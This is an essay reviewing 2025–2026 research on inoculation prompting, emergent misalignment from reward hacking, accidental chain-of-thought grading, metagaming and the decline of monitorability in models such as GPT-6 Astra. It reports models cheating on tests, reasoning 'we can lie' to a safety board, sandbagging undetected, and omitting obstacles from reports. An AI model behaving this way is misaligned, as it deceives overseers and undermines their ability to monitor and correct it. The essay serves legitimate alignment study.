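Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated Anthropic's result on an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained copies of it on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so the copies had to cheat to pass. They also told some copies that reward hacking "is considered aligned behavior in this case". With or without that sentence, the copies that learned to cheat ended up cheating nearly every time.

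The researchers then gave the models other opportunities to misbehave. In one scenario, a model could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system. In another, it could frame a colleague to expand its own role at a trading firm. On a combined score where higher is worse, copies that had cheated without permission scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Copies that had cheated with permission scored about the same as copies that had never learned to cheat.

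Other tests of inoculation had mixed results. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* found that strong inoculation cut emergent misalignment in three small models from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), the UK AI Security Institute team that found the effect of the KL penalty on reasoning, saw no clear benefit in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained one model six times with different added sentences, and the blackmail and framing tests showed the most misconduct after inoculation. This evidence is weaker than Jose and Stastny's, which comes from five runs for each condition. Cheating also didn't consistently lead to wider misconduct in the Institute's models, so inoculation had less to prevent.

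Inoculation can suppress a behaviour without replacing it with a good one. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) used it to reduce a model's agreement with users' wrong solutions to arithmetic problems. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* found that, on a rebuilt version of that kind of test, the method rarely got models to reject the false claim and supply the right answer.

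### Does permission remove the need for an excuse?

Both the reputational account and cognitive dissonance theory predict that the bookkeeper would stop making excuses if the charity allowed private dinners. Perhaps a model that has permission to cheat also has nothing to justify, and so never learns the habits of a rule-breaker.

Jose and Stastny tested something close to this idea. They trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. Afterwards, the model defended reward hacking when asked directly and in debate, and judged its own hacks more favourably. They then trained it to cheat, using instructions that did not say cheating was allowed. If believing that cheating is acceptable were enough to prevent wider misbehaviour, this model should have stayed well behaved elsewhere.

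The copy with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than every copy that had cheated without permission and without the documents. It was worse on all ten parts of the score, including unprompted deception of users and reasoning that did not match the output. A model with nothing to hide should have done better on those two. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents changed what the model said about hacking while strengthening an older association between hacking and misconduct. The documents had also made the model somewhat more willing to disrupt monitoring before it learned to cheat, so part of the difference may predate the cheating. Still, approving of cheating when asked evidently does not have the same effect as reading a permission during training.

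The permission may work for a reason unrelated to guilt or innocence. Training on an example changes a model less if the model already expected that example. In the simplest case, where a response has probability p, one example pushes its log-odds up in proportion to

1 − p

The push is 0.99 if the model would cheat 1% of the time under normal instructions, but 0.2 if an added sentence raises that rate to 80%. Because the added sentence can account for the cheating, training is less likely to change how the model behaves when the sentence is absent.

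Wichers and colleagues' results partly support this explanation. They fine-tuned models on examples of unwanted behaviour, with instructions that requested it. In four of five cases, instructions that drew out more of the behaviour before fine-tuning also gave better protection against it afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. The fifth case was an exception. None of its four instructions made a Qwen model cheat before fine-tuning, yet two of them left it writing more correct programs after fine-tuning than before, even though every training example was a hack. Small changes in wording also mattered. Replacing "Behave" with "Respond" in "Behave as if the above solution is correct" made the instruction much less effective.

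A commenter on the summary post *Inoculation prompting*, apparently a member of the project, said the team had abandoned an early theory close to the permission story, in which the instruction works by telling the model that cheating is allowed. In the commenter's view, the instruction works by prompting the model to behave worse than the training examples, so training creates no pressure to strengthen a cheating persona. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) also counts against the permission story, because it replaces the instruction with an adapter that doesn't express permission. The adapter carries the unwanted trait during training and is removed afterwards.

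Instructions that permit misbehaviour may not need to be as specific in reinforcement learning. Mallen points out that Anthropic succeeded with general permission in reinforcement learning, while Wichers and colleagues, who used fine-tuning, needed instructions that described the particular misbehaviour. A plausible reason is that in reinforcement learning the model writes its own hacks after reading the permission, so the permission helps to explain whichever hack it finds. Fine-tuning examples come from elsewhere, and a vague permission may not make those particular hacks any more likely.

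Alternatively, the model may learn to misbehave only when it sees something like the training instructions. Riché and Warncke, in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that training with a fixed instruction, even an arbitrary one, can stop a learned trait from appearing when the instruction is absent. When they varied the wording to weaken this link, some of the unwanted behaviour returned. This link cannot be the whole explanation, because *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* found that instructions requesting the trait protected models better than placebo instructions did.

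In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed how easily the misconduct can come back. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Without any instruction, the model mostly behaved well, but it gave misaligned answers when told "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". They also trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions with obvious lies. Under the original inoculating instruction, 21.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if the lies had come from another model, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. The lower figure is probably the better guide to reinforcement learning, where models also learn from their own attempts. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found a similar weakness in a related method: putting the word "quarantine" in the instructions raised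 a misalignment score from 0.21 to 0.51.

If permission had made the conduct innocent in the model's own terms, reminding the model of that permission should not make its conduct worse. The results look more like a habit the model has learned to reserve for certain settings. None of this shows what happens to the excuses themselves. Jose and Stastny's models would be a good place to look, because those with permission to cheat and those without it cheated at almost the same rate. A researcher could count how many hacks in each group came with an argument that the hack was acceptable. A difference between the groups could not be due to one of them cheating more.

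## Accidental grading and the newest models, 2026

In 2025, OpenAI advised developers against putting strong pressure on a model's chain of thought. In 2026, it found that it had accidentally graded some of its own models' reasoning during training, and Anthropic found that it had done the same. Earlier evidence about judges that read a model's reasoning had come from experiments, but the judges in these cases had been used to train commercial models.

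### What the graders saw

Much of the reward in commercial training comes from graders, which are language models that read a record of an attempt and score it. Developers who want to protect the chain of thought remove it from that record. At Anthropic, a technical error left it in for about 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes of Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The affected tasks were office work, using a computer through its graphical interface, and a small set of science and engineering problems, according to a description quoted in a reader's comment under Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

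Redwood lists two earlier lapses. A separate error had exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning to graders in fewer than one in 10,000 samples, mostly near the end of training. Graders had also seen Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether its staff should avoid this.

OpenAI built a system to detect such grading, ran it on past training, and found graded reasoning in several models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. The share was reportedly under 3.8% of samples for the worst affected. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, it was 1.5%.

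In Baker's experiment, the penalty applied directly to reasoning that revealed cheating. These graders scored whole attempts, so an admission reduced the model's reward only if it affected the score. For example, an office assistant that wrote in its reasoning that it had guessed a figure might get a lower score than one that guessed without mentioning it. That would be reputational pressure. If the reasoning had no effect on the score, there would be no such pressure, regardless of how many samples the grader read.

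Redwood mainly faults Anthropic for not reworking its process after the first error. It estimates that noticing the larger error would have taken a few person-hours, and that a fairly reliable check on all training environments would have taken a couple of person-weeks. One check it suggests is inspecting 100 random samples of what the graders receive. If 8% of samples contain the model's reasoning, the chance of missing it in all 100 is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about one in 4,000. The same inspection would have missed the earlier error at least 99% of the time, so Redwood also suggests changing only the chain of thought in a recorded attempt and checking whether the reward changes.

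Redwood softened the criticism by noting that Anthropic relied little on readable reasoning when it assessed the risk from these models, so protecting that reasoning was not a priority. In the same post, written before OpenAI published its findings, Redwood congratulated OpenAI on seemingly having kept its models' reasoning out of training.

### How OpenAI looked for damage

OpenAI showed Redwood Research a draft of its report before publication and added information in response to Redwood's questions. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes two main tests.

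In the first, OpenAI compared the scores of graders that could see the reasoning with those of graders that could not. They disagreed about as often as two graders that had slightly different instructions and could not see the reasoning. In the second, OpenAI tracked Guan and colleagues' monitorability score, which stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant, though not GPT-5.4 Thinking, and the score was again unaffected.

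OpenAI concluded that the grading probably had no substantial effect on how well monitors could read these models. Redwood mostly agrees, and its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news had caused him. His remaining concern is about effects too small or too specific for these tests to detect. Suppose a model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the graded attempts, and the grader marks down only those. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, that would be 1.5 in 100,000 attempts overall (Redwood's post mistakenly gives 1.5 in 10,000). The two kinds of grader would still agree on almost every attempt. The model could learn to stop mentioning the wish while its reasoning about everything else stayed as clear as before, and the monitorability score would not change.

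Guan and colleagues' own experiment with penalised topics supports this worry, since the damage showed in only one of their 13 evaluations.

Whether so weak a pressure can matter depends on the amount of training. Redwood's reviewer assumes that it adds up in proportion. If the reasoning accounts for a variation σ_c in the reward, and the reward varies by σ_R in total, then training on N attempts changes the reasoning about as much as

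N · σ_c / σ_R

attempts in which nothing but the reasoning affected the reward. With an invented 100 million attempts and a ratio of one in 10,000, that is the equivalent of 10,000 attempts graded purely on their reasoning. The simplest policy-gradient methods should behave like this when the steps are small, though the reviewer says that frontier training teams probably know much more about it.

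OpenAI has not published N, because the scale of its training is a commercial secret. Redwood guesses that the whole run for GPT-5.4 Thinking might have covered ten trillion tokens, in which case even 1.5 parts in 100,000 would be 150 million tokens. Redwood thought the suspect portion could exceed the total used in nearly all published research on the question, but it had mistakenly overestimated that portion tenfold, so the comparison is less alarming than it looks.

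OpenAI ran further experiments that deliberately put pressure on the reasoning, and all but one involved more affected samples than any released model had. OpenAI found no substantial change in the properties it measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. Redwood finds this compelling for those properties but wants the experiments repeated for rare admissions of bad aims, which might respond to pressure at a different speed. Redwood puts the chance that the grading suppressed such admissions at perhaps 3%.

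Even then, Redwood thinks the reasoning would probably reveal a harmful action while the model was planning it. But developers would lose the early evidence that a model had such aims. Redwood also warns that the report would not convince a reader who assumed OpenAI had chosen its evidence selectively, since several of the report's reassurances rest on unpublished data.

### Reasoning about the grader

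A model can learn that graders exist without seeing their scores. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI studied how often models reason about who might be grading or watching them. They call this metagaming, a term from tabletop games for using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. A model can metagame even if it is wrong about what the grader rewards or hasn't determined whether it is being tested.

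They examined saved versions of o3 from a stretch of reinforcement learning meant to improve its skills, before any safety training. On tests of whether the model behaves well, the share of attempts in which it wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. It never wrote this on tests of engineering skill, but broader reasoning about grading and oversight rose on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise, because in a scenario about falsifying logs, metagaming increased steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same.

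The incentives in a scenario mattered more. In one scenario, the model had to answer questions after learning that scoring above a certain threshold would block its deployment. The model's remarks about being evaluated became more common over training. The researchers found no such increase when they reversed the rule so that scoring below the threshold would block deployment.

Another scenario asked the model to fill in a private survey and then give a copy to a safety board, which could deny it upgrades if the answers looked too power-seeking. In one attempt the model reasoned, "This indicates they can't check. So we can lie". It then worried that a hidden evaluation might compare the two sets of answers. Kurzban's theory similarly predicts that people flatter themselves most about things others cannot verify. But the model considered only whether the board could catch it, and the published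 excerpt contains no argument that lying would be acceptable. Misconduct in this scenario fluctuated over training with no net change, so thinking more about oversight did not make the model lie more.

These results are relevant to the objection that a model may learn habits that earn reward without aiming for reward. Some of o3's reasoning referred to maximising "final reward" and wanting to pass. But that reward could just as well come from an automatic test as from someone's opinion. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also cannot say whether the model valued reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

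They also found the reasoning hard to search. The model increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever was grading it. It wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI", apparently using it for almost anything related to evaluation or deception.

Later training, which included safety training, reduced metagaming much more in one scenario than in another. In the scenario with an impossible coding task, it fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% of attempts. In the scenario about logs, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, while misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have kept reasoning about graders without writing it down. The researchers were still working on a way to tell these explanations apart.

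OpenAI's staff confirmed metagaming in only about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with Codex, its coding agent. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports on a study from November that instead measured how often six OpenAI models wrote that they suspected they were being evaluated. They did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes of real Codex use that OpenAI analysed. A model that writes this much more often in tests than in real use may also behave differently in the two settings.

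### From hardly any control to a good deal

A model gains little from knowing about a judge if it can't adjust what the judge reads. In December 2025, Guan and colleagues found most leading models "fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable". Their score measures what the reasoning happens to reveal. Three months later, OpenAI and researchers at three universities tested whether models could change their reasoning on request.

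Their test set, CoT-Control, has over 14,000 tasks in which the model must solve a problem while obeying an instruction about its chain of thought, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", used it, wrote "Oops", and then used it four more times. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives scores from 0.1% for DeepSeek R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with most models below 10%. OpenAI gives 15.4% as the highest score among current frontier models, presumably because it no longer counted Claude 3.7 Sonnet as one. The same models obeyed such instructions about their final answers 37.8% to 69.3% of the time.

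OpenAI welcomed these failures as good news for monitoring. Models also did worse when they reasoned for longer. Larger open models had more control than smaller ones. But reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer, reduced control by more than a factor of ten. Telling a model that someone was monitoring it raised control by at most four percentage points.

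That reassurance ended about six months later, when OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, reported that Astra had much more control over its chain of thought. Among chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model OpenAI used for comparison, followed it 16.1% of the time, and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, the comparison used more than 13,000 tasks.

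Monitorability also fell. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company as reporting a "substantial decrease" from earlier models. When OpenAI told Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning, Astra sometimes wrote much less reasoning. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that Astra shortened its reasoning disproportionately when it was doing something bad. OpenAI stresses that the monitors it uses in practice also see Astra's actions and still work reliably.

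OpenAI also told Astra to underperform on a test without revealing this, and Astra succeeded even against monitors designed to catch it. The company concluded that it probably could not reliably detect underperformance if the model attempted it covertly. But Astra did not seem able to hide reasoning it needed inside unrelated text. When OpenAI gave it a second, secret mathematics problem to solve alongside its main task, a monitor for irrelevant mathematics always detected the extra work.

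OpenAI took this to mean that, for the most part, Astra can evade monitors only when the misconduct needs no written reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that written reasoning can help with misconduct without revealing it. For example, the bookkeeper could work out on paper how much is left on the charity's card, and a treasurer who read the sums would learn nothing about the dinner. Bürger and colleagues' results on medical questions suggest that the objection is sound, since the models needed written reasoning to answer and still left out facts that had influenced that reasoning.

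Lower monitorability also makes apparent safety improvements harder to interpret. Financial Express reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra triggered roughly half as many of the more serious misconduct flags as Sol. Astra may have behaved better, as some of its other safety results suggest. But OpenAI's monitors read the chain of thought as well as the actions, so some of the decline could come from Astra's reasoning revealing less.

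### Why the findings of March and November differ

In September, Tomek Korbak of OpenAI attributed the decline in monitorability to a jump in intelligence. He said the company did not believe that direct pressure on the reasoning or changes in architecture had caused the decline. Critics doubted this, partly because Astra uses a small amount of recurrent depth, which means that it passes information through some of its layers more than once before writing the next piece of text. Recurrent depth reduces a transformer's need to write out hard reasoning, though OpenAI considers the effect in Astra minimal.

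An OpenAI study published on 10 November gave a broader explanation for the loss of transparency. According to the Russian business magazine Инк, the study examined training from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and linked the loss to architecture, training methods and the wish to save computation, as well as to the models' growing ability. It reportedly also found that reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models can raise controllability.

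The effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the reward measures, which could explain why this result seems to contradict the March one. The March result came from training that rewarded correct answers. Such training doesn't reward a model for following instructions about its reasoning, so its ability to follow them can fade. It also tends to lengthen the reasoning, which gives the model more chances to break those instructions. A company's later training may also reward following instructions or finishing with less computation, and either could improve that ability.

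A rough calculation indicates how much length alone can do. Suppose a model breaks the instruction with a small probability ε at each token. It then completes n tokens without a slip with probability

(1 − ε)ⁿ

At 1,000 tokens, Astra's score of 60.9% corresponds to about one slip every 2,000 tokens, and Sol's 16.1% to about one every 550. Sol would match Astra's score if it reasoned for only about 270 tokens. Training a model to be brief can therefore raise its controllability even if it slips just as often per token. Shorter reasoning can't explain the whole difference between Sol and Astra, because OpenAI compared them at similar lengths.

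This reconciliation is plausible but untested. Researchers could help check it by training two copies of one model, rewarding one only for correct answers and the other also for brevity, and then comparing them at equal lengths. In some of the November study's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors, so controllability is only an indirect sign of risk.

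### A monitor that did worse with more evidence

In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute warned that the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode. Its staff then tracked the relevant properties in the models they tested before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the Institute had expected.

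In November, Exame reported a result from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra. In a simulation by the Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra acted as a monitor and read records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought.

Howe and Carroll also found that their small monitor approved violations after reading the reasoning, but they counted only cases where the reasoning did harm. The Institute's figures are overall miss rates, so they account for any violations that the reasoning helped to catch. On these records, the monitor missed more violations when it was also given the reasoning.

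According to Exame, OpenAI's card gives neither the number of records nor a reason for the decline. If both conditions used the same records and the figures are simple proportions, there must have been at least 37 records, because no smaller number produces both 19% and 51% after rounding. With 37 records, the monitor would have missed seven violations without the reasoning and 19 with it, a difference that chance would seldom produce if the records were independent. The missing reason matters more than the missing number, because several explanations are possible and they have different implications for self-justification.

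Astra's reasoning may have persuaded the monitor that the violations were acceptable. It may have been so bland that suspicious actions looked routine, or so long that it distracted the monitor from them. The Institute itself points to the risk that models from the same family share blind spots, in which case a monitor from another company might have done better. OpenAI had temporarily asked the Institute to use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning, which the Institute says made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

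A researcher with the records could separate most of these explanations by checking whether the reasoning defended each newly missed violation, left it out or discussed it openly. Replacing the reasoning with neutral text of the same length would show how much of the effect was distraction. Until someone runs these tests, the result is good evidence that reasoning can mislead a strong monitor but weak evidence that excuses were the cause. Exame also mentions tests, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, in which reading the reasoning helped monitors find problems that the actions alone had not revealed.

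OpenAI's description of GPT-6.2 suggests that the models stay silent about misconduct more than they justify it. In passages that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that the new Astra was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, and that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work.

### Reward, ability and inheritance

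A model's reasoning can become less revealing because training rewarded reasoning that looked good, because the model needs to write less of it down, or because the model learned from text that already lacked the revealing parts. Only the first cause involves grading the model's own reasoning.

If reward for looking good were the cause, the model's reasoning should mainly omit what counts against it. Astra's results partly fit this pattern. *Astra is hard to monitor* observes that the decline is mostly in evaluations where honest reasoning could cause trouble for the model, such as those on destructive actions and health questions, while some other evaluations show almost no decline. But the commentary notes that the results also depend on how much a task requires written reasoning. Astra's brevity when told it is being monitored could also come from its training text, which may now include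 many discussions of AI companies monitoring chains of thought.

Greater ability should shorten the reasoning on harmless tasks too, and Astra does use fewer tokens in general. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that Astra, without writing any reasoning, can solve mathematics problems that would take a person about 30 minutes, well above the trend for earlier GPT models. The Institute cautions that some of the problems may have appeared in Astra's training, which would inflate the estimate. Brevity is unlikely to be the whole explanation either, because The Stack quotes OpenAI as finding Astra harder to monitor than Sol at most output lengths, even when the monitor had access to everything.

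Inheritance has received less attention, although OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of older ones. In the earlier invented example, eight rounds of training with a penalty on stated plans left about 99% of the remaining hacks without one. Suppose a developer trains a new model to imitate the resulting model and then removes the penalty. Hacks with and without a stated plan now earn the same reward, so training favors neither, and about 99% of the new model's hacks will still have no stated plan. The new model's reasoning reflects the pressure on its predecessor, even though no judge has ever read that reasoning. To that extent, models do now have something like the ancestry that reputational theories of human self-justification rely on.

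Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suspects that this has already happened. He thinks Anthropic's models write out much less of their reasoning than OpenAI's did, and that accidental grading is not the main cause. He suggests that Anthropic's models don't distinguish sharply between their reasoning and their answers, so training on answers affects both. The examples that first teach them to reason may also show a model that has clearly worked something out without writing it down. The March figures give his view some support, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest controllability in that study and came before every model on Redwood's list of incidents.

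The Anthropic error could provide a better test, as the reader who quoted the list of affected tasks hints. It exposed the models' reasoning to graders in office work, computer use and some science problems, but not in programming. If grading changed the models, they should have more control over their reasoning in the exposed areas than in programming, and the difference should be larger than in similar models that Anthropic trained without the error. If the models instead inherited the habit from older models, it should appear before reinforcement learning begins.
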